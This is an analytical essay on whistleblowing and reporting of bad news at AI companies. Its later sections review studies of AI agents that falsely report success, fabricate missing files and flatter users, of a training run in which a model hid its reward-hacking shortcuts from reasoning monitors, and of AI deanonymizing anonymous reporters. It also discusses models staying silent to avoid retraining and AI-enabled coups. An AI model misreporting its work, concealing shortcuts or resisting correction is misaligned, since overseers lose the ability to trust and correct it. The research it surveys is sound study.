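OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, covers employees, contractors and interns. It handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. Someone who reports fraud or harassment should get an acknowledgment within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, the company may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

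When someone reports a worry about a dangerous model, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but it does not open a formal investigation. It can send the question to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or decide that the right people have already considered it. The policy sets no deadline for this review, although California law requires monthly updates for some people who report concerns.

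This would work well for the researcher in the launch example if the chief executive hadn't heard about the fault. But if the executive knew and had decided to launch anyway, the compliance team could follow the policy exactly and close the case without telling the board.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation is fairly broad. It includes deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could pass off a retaliatory bad review as either. Staff may report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. The policy doesn't give them the same freedom to speak to an independent evaluator, which the 2024 letter had asked for. Misconduct under the policy also includes using unapproved communication channels, accessing systems improperly and making unauthorized disclosures to outsiders. An employee who is right about a danger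 and raises it in good faith could therefore still lose her job for how she raised it.

AIWI reviewed the policy and warns that its protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding. The company has not promised that it won't use attorney-client privilege to hide the results of an investigation. AIWI also could not tell how separate the people who handle reports are from the lawyers, human resources staff and executives.

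Anthropic published its whistleblowing rules in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls them partial because they cover only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for managing dangerous AI abilities. The researcher could use the rules if that plan had promised to fix her kind of fault before launch. The table compares the two systems, using Anthropic's scaling policy as it stood in late 2025.

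| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a safety report? | A manager or the compliance team, which also runs the anonymous hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or a director if the report is about that officer |
| Who looks into it? | Compliance, with the company's experts | The company |
| Who can overrule the chief executive? | The board, whose safety committee can delay a launch | The board |
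| Does anyone outside learn the results? | The policy does not provide for it | The company has disclosed some breaches, such as tests it finished three days late |

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A co-founder can get a problem fixed quickly, but a new recruit might hesitate to tell a co-founder that the company has broken its word.

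In both companies, only directors can overrule the chief executive, and their formal power may have little effect in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Staff can therefore act together against a board, but in this case they did so to keep the chief executive.

### Ratings and surveys

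The Future of Life Institute includes whistleblowing in its ratings of AI companies. According to AIWI, the institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 in the January 2026 edition for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety problems. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

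These scores measure what companies have put in writing. A company that scores 0 has published nothing, but its managers may still treat critics decently. OpenAI scored 7 and still had a bitter dispute nine months later. Some of the information comes from the companies themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic described its protections in a company survey before it had a public policy. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) shows that the survey's questions mainly cover protections for current full-time employees, so a good answer may not apply to contractors.

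Evidence from AI staff is thinner. Besides AIWI's interviews, there is a July 2026 open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Many employees are evidently willing to criticize the industry in public. But an employer can hardly fire a thousand people for signing a letter. It could more easily fire the researcher with the failed test, who would be objecting alone.

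A university could get better evidence by running a garbled survey at several AI companies at once. It might ask employees whether a superior had pressed them in the past year to delay, soften or drop a safety finding. If 1,000 people answered, garbling at the rate used in Bangladesh would typically add an error of only about 1.5 percentage points to the estimate. Companies would have to let their staff take part, and the ones with the most to hide would probably refuse.

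### The case for secrecy and discretion

AI companies have good reasons to guard information. A competitor or a foreign government could save years of work by stealing a model or the methods behind it, and an insider could plausibly help them. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Aschenbrenner himself complained that OpenAI protected its secrets too poorly, so people who care about safety can want more secrecy.

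Outside scrutiny also depends on confidentiality. A company that lets evaluators read its internal records needs to control what they see and what they may repeat. If employees pass extra material to evaluators in private, even with good intentions, the next company may refuse to let evaluators in. Employees may fairly object that evaluators who see only what management selects can't do their job. The company could address this by agreeing in advance on what evaluators may ask for and whom they may talk to.

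Executives also need room to make decisions, because competent researchers disagree about whether a model is safe and someone has to choose. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff to accept that a decision they dislike may still have been made in good faith after a proper debate. Complete protection from dismissal would also encourage false reports, as it did in the Hamburg experiment.

These arguments support confidentiality agreements, security investigations and some dismissals. They don't justify a lifelong ban on criticism or a refusal to tell employees why they were dismissed. Korbak says that OpenAI gave the reason only orally, with no details of what Korbak had said or when. An employee who doesn't know which conversation broke the rules can't defend herself, and her colleagues can't learn which conversations to avoid, so they may stop talking to evaluators altogether.

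### Ways to make the promises more binding

An outside arbiter could judge a disputed dismissal without exposing the company's secrets. In the October case, OpenAI could have privately shown the arbiter the messages, the access logs, and how it had treated other employees who broke the same rules. The arbiter would have published only a verdict. If OpenAI was right, an independent finding would have reassured its staff more than its own statement did. The company and its employees would need to choose the arbiter together, for a fixed term, because an arbiter who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to agree with it.

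Arbiters make mistakes, and some wouldn't understand the work. They could decide whether a dismissal was retaliation much more easily than whether a launch was safe. A company might accept their rulings on retaliation and leave launch safety to its board, provided every unresolved warning reached the board before the launch.

A second proposal is to keep paying an employee during the dispute. At the median Anthropic engineer's pay, a six-month dispute would cost the company roughly $280,000. That is a small sum for the company, but without it the employee might settle because she can't afford to wait. The payments would have to include shares due to vest in those months. Like other protections, this one would attract some weak complaints. The company could limit them by letting the arbiter end the payments early if a complaint was plainly baseless, and order repayment if the employee had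 lied.

Companies could also publish figures on what happens to reports, such as how many safety reports they receive, how long they take to answer them and how many change a decision. AIWI distinguishes between being open about a whistleblowing policy and being open about how well it works. A company could do well on the second kind of openness by admitting that its whistleblowers were unhappy and that some had suffered retaliation.

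The most informative figure may be how many people leave within a year of reporting a problem. Suppose 40 employees raise safety concerns and 8 of them leave, when 10% of comparable staff normally would. Chance alone would produce at least 8 departures only about 4% of the time. With 8 reporters, chance would produce at least 2 departures about 19% of the time, so a small company would need to combine several years of figures or pool them with other companies'. Some reporters would leave out of disappointment rather than because of punishment, and the company could not track those who reported anonymously. It would also have to count departures under confidential settlements, or it could improve its record by paying people to leave and keep silent.

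## Tests of whether AI systems report bad news

Leaders now use AI systems to summarize documents, run tests and report on finished work. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that these systems often side with whoever is asking and sometimes report success after a task has failed, even though, unlike employees, they have no shares or career to protect.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes the simplest test of sycophancy, which is to challenge a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and see whether the model abandons it. SycEval, a tougher test, continues the challenge with claims of expertise, arguments and citations. In a test of opinions, users describe their background and beliefs and then ask which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice, counts how often a model soothes the user,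 avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. It also includes quarrels told once from each side, so a model that clears both narrators of blame has contradicted itself.

Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward the user's position, and the answer gets worse. A model that changes its assessment because the chief executive supplied a missing test result is responding correctly to new evidence. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers have not checked whether people see the answers labeled sycophantic that way. Users may see some of them as ordinary politeness.

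Training on human approval can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people lean even slightly toward answers that match their beliefs, the assistant learns to give such answers. *PARROT* (2025) credits Sharma and colleagues with showing that models trained on such comparisons favor answers that fit the user's views. Prendergast's yes men arise similarly, when a supervisor judges work by his own opinion.

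Approval may not be the main cause, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers that raters preferred. Two had a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check. These are the three models' average scores, where higher means more sycophantic.

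| Test | After predicting text | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Matching the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or evasive personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The big increases in the second and third rows came earlier, when the models were trained to imitate example answers that developers had selected. If this holds for other models, developers can't blame sycophancy entirely on users who like flattery.

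The first column is the least reliable, because a model trained only to predict text is bad at conversation and may drop an answer through confusion. The three models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may have quite different rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that changing a finished model can make it much more sycophantic.

A leader who tells an AI assistant "I think we're ready to launch" and gets agreement has therefore learned very little. The leader could ask the same question in two separate conversations, once as a supporter of the launch and once as an opponent. If the answer changes to match the leader's stated view, it is worthless as advice. This test wouldn't work on an employee, who would remember the first conversation.

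### Agents that report success after failing

Sycophancy tests mostly concern opinions and answers. But a leader who hands a whole task to an AI agent also depends on the agent's report of what it did, much as a manager depends on a subordinate's.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its question from research on employees who hide failures from superiors. The researchers sabotaged a test environment, for example by disabling the tool for opening files, and gave 11 models 200 tasks in it without asking them to lie.

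| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It couldn't open the file | Answered without mentioning the problem | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered without mentioning the problem | 76% | 55–90% |
| It couldn't open the file, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| It had no tool for downloading a document | Didn't report the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
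| The document didn't exist | Didn't report the failed download | 61% | 0–83% |

In the last situation, agents also invented the missing document and saved it under the requested name 45% of the time. Some then analyzed it as if it were genuine.

Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the final report look more successful than the work. Some of the agents' records are stronger evidence of deception, because they contain notes such as "No results found!" followed by a confident answer. This resembles the evidence from China's famine, when officials' handling of grain contradicted their reports.

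The suggested causes are less sinister. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and when a tool fails, it produces only a line of text, which an agent can easily overlook. Many tasks also required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to say that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. In a separate trial with the same three models, telling them to report problems and not to guess lowered the share from 64–83% to 25–50%.

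#### A form with a space for bad news

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, had more success with a different kind of instruction. They showed six models a request and a record of a tool failing, and collected 3,600 responses. With no special instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. Telling them to be open about failures cut that to 9.3%. The rate fell to 0.8% when the models had to fill in fields for the task's status, the evidence, any limitation and the next action. Claude Sonnet 5's rate, initially among the highest, fell from 34% to zero.

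Every task in this trial had failed, so it can't show whether the form would also make agents report failures that hadn't happened. The researchers also changed the wording and layout together, so they don't know which helped.

The models made false claims mostly in response to two kinds of request. When users insisted on a definite choice, three of the models, given no special instructions, falsely claimed success 85% of the time. The models also often made false claims when users pressed them to conceal a failure. They almost never did so when requests were neutral. The requests also differed in content, so pressure may not explain the whole gap. But a middle manager who wants a failed test to look like a success may find that an AI agent will help, and the chief executive will read only the finished report.

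#### Reports from real work

Sabotaged tests may exaggerate how often agents mislead people in practice, but programmers' records of their work with agents give some idea of the ordinary rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, while the overall rate of problems declined. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of users' complaints concerned agents that misstated what they had done.

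Complaints miss false reports that nobody noticed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by checking a random sample of 435 reports against the agents' records. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Given the sample size, the true rate for similar sessions is probably between 33% and 42%.

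Of the false claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. After the user complained, the agent discovered that its code had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had claimed a result without checking it, but it had apparently hidden nothing.

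Other tests also suggest that much misreporting comes from agents losing track of their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents state what stage they had reached in customer service tasks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 12% of the time in between. For several models, most of the wrong midway reports named a stage the agent had already passed. Those reports understated its progress, which an agent trying to impress its user would be unlikely to do. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time midway, once the researchers allowed for its unusual formatting, but only 48% of the time after finishing.

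In another trial, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. A leader whose work passes through a chain of agents could therefore have every agent report that the work is complete while a step remains undone.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested AI agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read the sites as text declared almost every run complete, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. A leader can learn as little from an agent that always declares success as from courtiers who praise every plan. One agent received a forged confirmation that it had returned an item, and it finished without looking up the order.

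### The accidental penalty at Google

These studies measure how finished models behave. Google has described a training mistake that made a model less open about its own shortcuts. Shortcuts are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often mention shortcuts in that reasoning, which gives developers a chance to notice them.

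Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's longer safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

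A developer who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have thought it a success, because the telltale words there fell by 61%. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, a developer who assumed that shortcuts fell by the same percentage would have expected 39 at the end. The signs in the model's solutions suggest that the number would instead have risen to 126. The number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The telltale words fell much more than the number of mentioned shortcuts, presumably because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but used fewer of those words.

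Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, and two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning.

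That policy resembles the FAA's general rule against using pilots' confidential reports to penalize them. Google can still penalize a shortcut it finds in a model's solution without penalizing the reasoning.

### Rewarding honesty separately

Leaving a model's admissions unpunished gives it no incentive to make them. In 2025, OpenAI went further in its work on training models to confess, rewarding honesty separately from success at the task.

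Scoring a model's honesty separately from its task performance can change which behavior training favors. Suppose a model earns 1 point when a task looks finished and loses it for admitting a shortcut. Training will then favor hiding the shortcut, which scores 1, over admitting it, which scores 0. If admitting a shortcut no longer lowers the task score and an accurate account earns another point, the model gets 2 points for admitting the shortcut and 1 for hiding it, so training favors admitting it.

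But the model still scores higher by taking the shortcut than by trying honestly, failing and reporting the failure, which earns only 1 point in this scheme. Developers can learn from confessions that a shortcut exists and then repair the test that allowed it. If they deducted points for confessing, the model would again have an incentive to hide the shortcut.

The scheme also requires a grader that can tell true confessions from false ones. If the grader gives a point for any confession, a model can earn it by confessing to things it didn't do, much as employees in the Hamburg experiment sent more false reports once every report brought protection. Rewarding honesty also would not have led the agent with the database to report its failed repair, because it had not detected the failure.

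Automatic checks can catch some of these cases. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's claims with the record of what it did. It scored 93% on a measure that gives true and false reports equal weight, about 13 points better than simply asking the same AI model to look for false claims. Such a check works only if the record is complete and contains the relevant facts.

### How far the comparison with people holds

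Punishing disclosure made it rarer in both the Google run and the Hamburg experiment, but for different reasons. An employee decides to keep quiet because she expects to be punished. Training adjusts a model so that it produces penalized text less often, which can happen without the model expecting or fearing anything.

The remedies therefore differ. A promise not to punish is meant to change what an employee expects, and it would not help with an agent that skips over an error message out of habit. In the trial by Zhu and colleagues, a form with a field for limitations nearly eliminated false claims of success. The researcher in the launch example could fill in the same form and still leave out the fault, because the form wouldn't change what happens to her afterwards.

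Developers can also change a model directly, though not always as much as they would like. Guo and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to be less deceptive. When a document didn't exist, GPT-5 always said so, but when it couldn't open a file, it failed to mention this 63% of the time.

An AI system is easier to study than an employee because engineers can put it in the same situation a thousand times and read exactly what information it had. They can measure *r* from the launch example, the chance that whoever finds a fault reports it, which nobody can do for the staff. GPT-5's results show that they have to measure it separately for each kind of task.

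AI systems are worse sources of bad news than human subordinates in two ways. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a leader who consults three copies may learn little more than from one. The same can happen with subordinates who share a fear. A leader who dislikes warnings can also have an assistant adjusted until it gives fewer. Employees pressured to give fewer warnings might resign or complain to the board.

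### Channels for AI systems and promises to them

An AI agent that works for a middle manager may find a failed test that the manager would rather hide. One proposal is to give AI systems a channel for raising such concerns with someone other than the manager, such as the company's safety team. This would suit agents that report problems when a form asks for them.

False alarms are the most practical objection. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 20 involve something a safety team should know about. If the agents report 16 of those and wrongly report one in a thousand of the others, the team gets about 116 reports a day, only 14% of them correct. Staff could screen the reports with automatic checks first, but the checks would discard some real warnings. An outsider could also plant false evidence to set off a report, since agents accept forged confirmations.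 Employees might tell an assistant less if they knew it could report them, and a chief executive who controls the reporting channel can close it.

A second proposal is to make promises to AI systems and keep them. A company might promise that it won't delete a model for admitting that it had sabotaged a task. If a future model does weigh the consequences of its admissions, as an employee would, a promise it believed could lead it to disclose information the company couldn't get otherwise.

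A model would have less reason than an employee to believe such a promise. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't remember how the company treated earlier models, and its developers decide what it learns about them. It can't take the company to court for breaking the promise. Developers also test models with invented scenarios, so a model would have some reason to think any promise was part of a test. It would help a little if the company published the promise and let an outside body confirm that it had been kept, provided developers didn't teach models false accounts of what happened.

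It is also unclear what a company could safely offer a model in return for confessing. A Danish air traffic controller who has to retrain after a mistake keeps his view of the world, but a company that learns of a dangerous tendency in a model will want to train it away. If the model cares about keeping that tendency, the prospect of retraining gives it a reason to stay silent. Promising never to retrain it would leave the danger in place, and larger rewards for confessing could encourage a model to misbehave so that it had something to confess.

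Critics can also object that present models may have no interests for a promise to serve, in which case the company gives something up for nothing. A modest promise, such as storing a copy of a retired model, may cost so little that this hardly matters. A company would need much better evidence that its models respond to promises before making one that limits how it can correct the models.

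## How AI changes what leaders need and what staff risk

A leader who can punish subordinates usually also needs their work, which is one reason to listen to them. AI may weaken that reason and make it easier to find out who complained. The writing on leaders' dependence on staff consists mostly of arguments about the future. Researchers have begun to test the risks to staff, but mainly on students, online volunteers and people imagining a workplace.

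### Orders that need nobody's consent

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has needed help from many people, each of whom could refuse, stall or tell someone. If AI could do the work of those soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader who controlled it would no longer need their consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen: a leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to him, someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

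The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. Suppose the chief executive in the launch example wants to release the model and hide the fault. If 20 people have to help, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing the plan, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If AI agents do most of the work and only three people have to help, that chance falls to 14%. Both figures would be lower if a shared fear kept everyone quiet.

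This argument holds only if the AI systems are capable and obedient enough to replace these people. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily also use humans to control it. He would still need someone to tell him when the AI was failing or disobeying. A few engineers could therefore become more valuable to him than his generals, although he might fear them for the same reason.

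AI may also make subordinates less dependent on their leaders. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* proposes that employees who can get help from AI feel more powerful with their boss, and so speak up more. That seems plausible for an employee who needs her manager's expertise, but AI help does much less for one whose manager decides whether she keeps her job and her shares.

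### A weaker reason to keep the promise

In the reputation model, a leader resists retaliating only if the gain from it is below a limit, which depends on *V*, the value of honest reports. If AI supplies 80% of the information that staff once gave, *V* falls from 1 to 0.2. For a patient leader with a δ of 0.9, the limit falls from 9 to 1.8. Retaliation with a gain of 3 would have been a mistake for this leader before, but is now in the leader's interest.

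AI can also increase what a leader gains from retaliation. Suppose a leader would gain 3 by silencing a researcher but lose 1.5 without her work. The net gain is 1.5, so the leader leaves her alone even with the lower limit. If an AI agent can do her work, the net gain rises to 3 and she is no longer safe.

The leader can easily overestimate what AI supplies when agents report success after failing. If AI replaces only half of what staff provided, *V* is 0.5 and the true limit is 4.5. A leader who believes AI replaces 80% will still punish the researcher for a gain of 3, even though the future information lost is worth more than what the leader gains by punishing her.

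### Seeing past officials, or believing their errors

Some people expect AI to let leaders stop relying on officials who are afraid to tell them the truth. An official can falsify a harvest report, but it is much harder to falsify satellite images, freight records and records of millions of purchases so that they all agree. China's automatic pollution monitors show that machines can correct officials' figures when the fact is easy to measure. AI could extend this to facts that nobody thought to measure, by finding patterns across many records.

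In companies, AI could carry messages past middle managers. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) asked workers and managers to imagine AI agents standing in for managers. Some expected the agents to pass on feedback more impartially than people do. Their answers show what people hope for, but not how such agents would behave.

In the earlier example of five managers, only about a third of the bad news reached the leader. An AI system that read every original report could deliver all of it, but only if staff kept writing it down. If staff who knew about the system reported less than a third of the bad news they used to, the leader would hear less than before.

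Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue the opposite in *Spirals of Delusion*. A machine learning system trained on distorted data learns the distortions, and its apparent confidence makes them harder to doubt. Democracies have this problem too, but their critics and voters can point out the errors. Machine learning looks attractive to autocrats, who want to know what people think without holding free elections, but they may never discover the bias as the system feeds their own beliefs back to them.

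An invented example shows how a check can miss the error. Two factories each have 100 faults. Workers at the first are frightened and report 10, while workers at the second report 40. An AI system trained on these reports rates the second factory four times as risky, so the company sends eight inspectors there and two to the first. Each inspector finds five more faults, which makes 40 at the second factory and 10 at the first. This is the same ratio as in the reports, so it seems to confirm the system's rating.

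Dividing the number of faults found by the number of inspectors gives five per inspector in both places, so the error is easy to correct if somebody looks for it and dares to point it out. Farrell and colleagues' argument is strongest where such errors go unnoticed or unreported.

Rulers may also choose bad AI systems. A dictator who values loyalty over competence, like the one in Egorov and Sonin's model, might prefer a system that agrees with him to an accurate one. He could easily find one that agrees, because AI systems tend to be sycophantic.

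Both sides can be right about different data. AI should help most with records nobody had a reason to falsify, and least with reports by frightened people who know the leader will read them. To test this, researchers could train one model on officials' reports and another on independent measurements, then compare both models' estimates with figures that statisticians later corrected. Even the better model would miss doubts that a general or researcher never wrote down.

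### Identifying an anonymous reporter

An anonymous report protects its author only while nobody can work out who wrote it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents can identify anonymous writers. The researchers found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and had an AI system summarize each user's posts without names, links or account handles. An agent then searched the web for each person. It identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile.

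People who link an account to their real name probably hide less carefully than a whistleblower would, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also say the agents used clues a skilled investigator would recognize, such as career history and interests. The main change is the price, since a company that would never have paid an investigator to study every hotline report could run an agent on 250 of them for $1,000 or less.

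An employer also has a much easier task than searching the whole web, because only a few people could have written the report. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested a task closer to the employer's, which was to pick the author of an anonymous scientific paper from a short list of candidates. Human researchers chose correctly 11% of the time and AI models 42%. If the models did as well with ten suspects in a company, a manager who acted on their first choice would punish an innocent person 58% of the time. That accuracy is too low to justify a dismissal, but a manager can quietly leave someone out of meetings without giving a reason.

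Neither study used workplace reports. A hotline message may be only a paragraph long, which makes its author harder to identify, but an employer may have years of each suspect's emails to compare it with.

#### What this means for hotlines

A hotline can remove some of the clues to who wrote a report by having AI rewrite it before anyone at the company sees it, provided the company cannot read the original. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an AI agent identify which features of a news article pointed to its author, then used that analysis to guide a rewrite. The new version was harder to attribute and kept the meaning.

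Rewriting a researcher's report hides her style, but the content can still identify her. If only three people tested the model in long conversations, a report on those tests narrows the search to those three, however it is worded. An outside body that reran the test and passed on its own result would protect her better.

#### What this means for garbled reporting

Garbled reporting is safer from this kind of analysis because a "yes" or "no" has no writing style. A language model also can't tell which answers the software flipped. A company that added a comment box would lose this advantage.

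The protection still depends on what else the employer knows. When the software flips a share *f* of "no" answers, a recorded "yes" multiplies the odds that a person really complained by 1/*f*. At a rate of 20%, the odds rise fivefold, so a "yes" raised the chance of a real complaint only from 10% to 36% in the earlier example. But if the employer had already used software that reads staff messages to put the chance that an employee complained at 50%, a recorded "yes" would raise it to 83%. Flipping half of the "no" answers would limit the rise to 67%, but it would also make the survey less precise. An employer who monitors its staff closely therefore needs to garble more answers to give them the same protection.

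### Speaking up while someone is watching

Monitoring might silence people even if it never identifies anyone. Amba Kak directs the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects. She argues in the institute's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages* that reading staff messages has a "chilling effect" on what people say at work. The evidence that monitoring causes stress is stronger. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, which combined studies of more than 23,000 people. In it, monitoring tended to increase stress and had no overall relationship with performance.

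*How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), from the German university FAU, describes an experiment in which 886 people read about imaginary workplaces. They expected to feel more anxious about being judged, and were less willing to accept monitoring, when managers could see the monitoring data. An employee with that anxiety might well keep bad news to herself, but the experiment didn't measure this.

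GAO's *Why do I feel somebody's watching me?* reports that some workers think tracking makes it risky to organize for better conditions. Organizing also matters for honest reports, because leaders find it harder to punish people who have agreed to act together.

By contrast, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice in the algorithmic era*, surveyed 260 Chinese delivery riders and drivers whose work is managed by algorithms and found that those who felt more algorithmic control said they spoke up more, with a correlation of 0.46. Liang and colleagues suggest that clear rules made the system seem fair.

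This is weaker evidence against a chilling effect than it looks. The survey asked about suggestions such as ideas for new procedures, which a platform may welcome. Its measure of control also included whether the algorithm assigned work intelligently, so workers who liked the platform may have scored high on both questions. Speaking up was more closely related to whether workers thought the platform valued their advice (0.60), which fits other evidence that people keep quiet when they expect nothing to change.

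Laws can make monitoring more visible. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) counts 28 American states with some kind of workplace privacy law, and describes a 2026 Maine act that requires employers to notify staff of monitoring. A notice would at least warn the researcher to avoid her work laptop, but it wouldn't stop her manager from reading what she had already written.

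A hotline that promises anonymity can still fail if the employer's records show who opened its website and when. Staff need to be able to reach it from their own phones, outside the company's network. They need to be able to answer a garbled survey the same way, because software that records keystrokes would capture the true answer before it was garbled. The interviewers in Bangladesh avoided this problem by calling workers outside working hours.

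Monitoring can also help an honest employee. A saved message proves that she warned her manager, and access logs may show that the manager read it. But these records help her only if she or an arbiter can get them, and the employer usually decides who can.

### Confiding in a machine

An employee who won't tell her manager about a problem might tell an AI system. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked 186 people in China to imagine noticing a flaw in their boss's plans. Their willingness to mention it averaged 7.13 on a nine-point scale if the boss was an AI system and 6.70 if the boss was human. A second experiment found a similar difference for a problem with how work was divided, but none for conflict within the team.

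The difference is small, and the participants had nothing to lose. The imaginary boss had also just asked for complaints. Still, people were more willing to speak to the AI even though it decided their pay and workload. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a belief that machines are fairer, but employees might abandon that belief after seeing a machine punish somebody.

Studies give mixed results on whether people speak more frankly to AI interviewers, which have no power over them. *MimiTalk* (2025) found that people were franker with an AI interviewer about academic dishonesty and unethical uses of AI. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be judging them. But *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment with 286 people, reports no difference between a chatbot and a human.

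An AI interviewer may get people to say more without getting more useful information. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to text interviews with a person or an AI system about getting help with their studies. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. Two coders found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, though the trial was too small to rule one out. Only students in the AI interviews skipped questions. In *MimiTalk*, human interviewers got richer accounts of particular bad experiences, the sort of detail a leader needs to find a fault.

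None of these interview studies compared an AI interviewer with the employee's own manager. The human interviewers were strangers who could not fire anyone, so the studies may understate how much an AI interviewer would help a frightened employee. They may also overstate it, because a student has less reason than an employee to wonder who will read the transcript.

#### Who holds the transcript

Even if an AI interviewer doesn't judge an employee, her manager can later read what she said and judge her for it. Removing some identifying details may not keep her anonymous. Anthropic did this before publishing 125 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the transcripts in which scientists discussed past research, and judged that it correctly identified 9 of the scientists, though they couldn't fully verify the matches. An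 interviewer that gets people to write more also gives more clues to anyone trying to identify them.

*Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, confirmed that people tend to tell chatbots too much. Letting participants edit the transcript afterwards with an AI assistant reduced the personal details without making the answers less useful. Ordinary meeting software carries a similar risk. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes an American case in which an AI notetaker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after one participant had left.

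Guven and colleagues used a small model on their own server to interview students, so no AI company received the answers. An employer could use the same arrangement to keep every transcript for itself, so an employee's protection depends on who owns the server and who can demand its contents.

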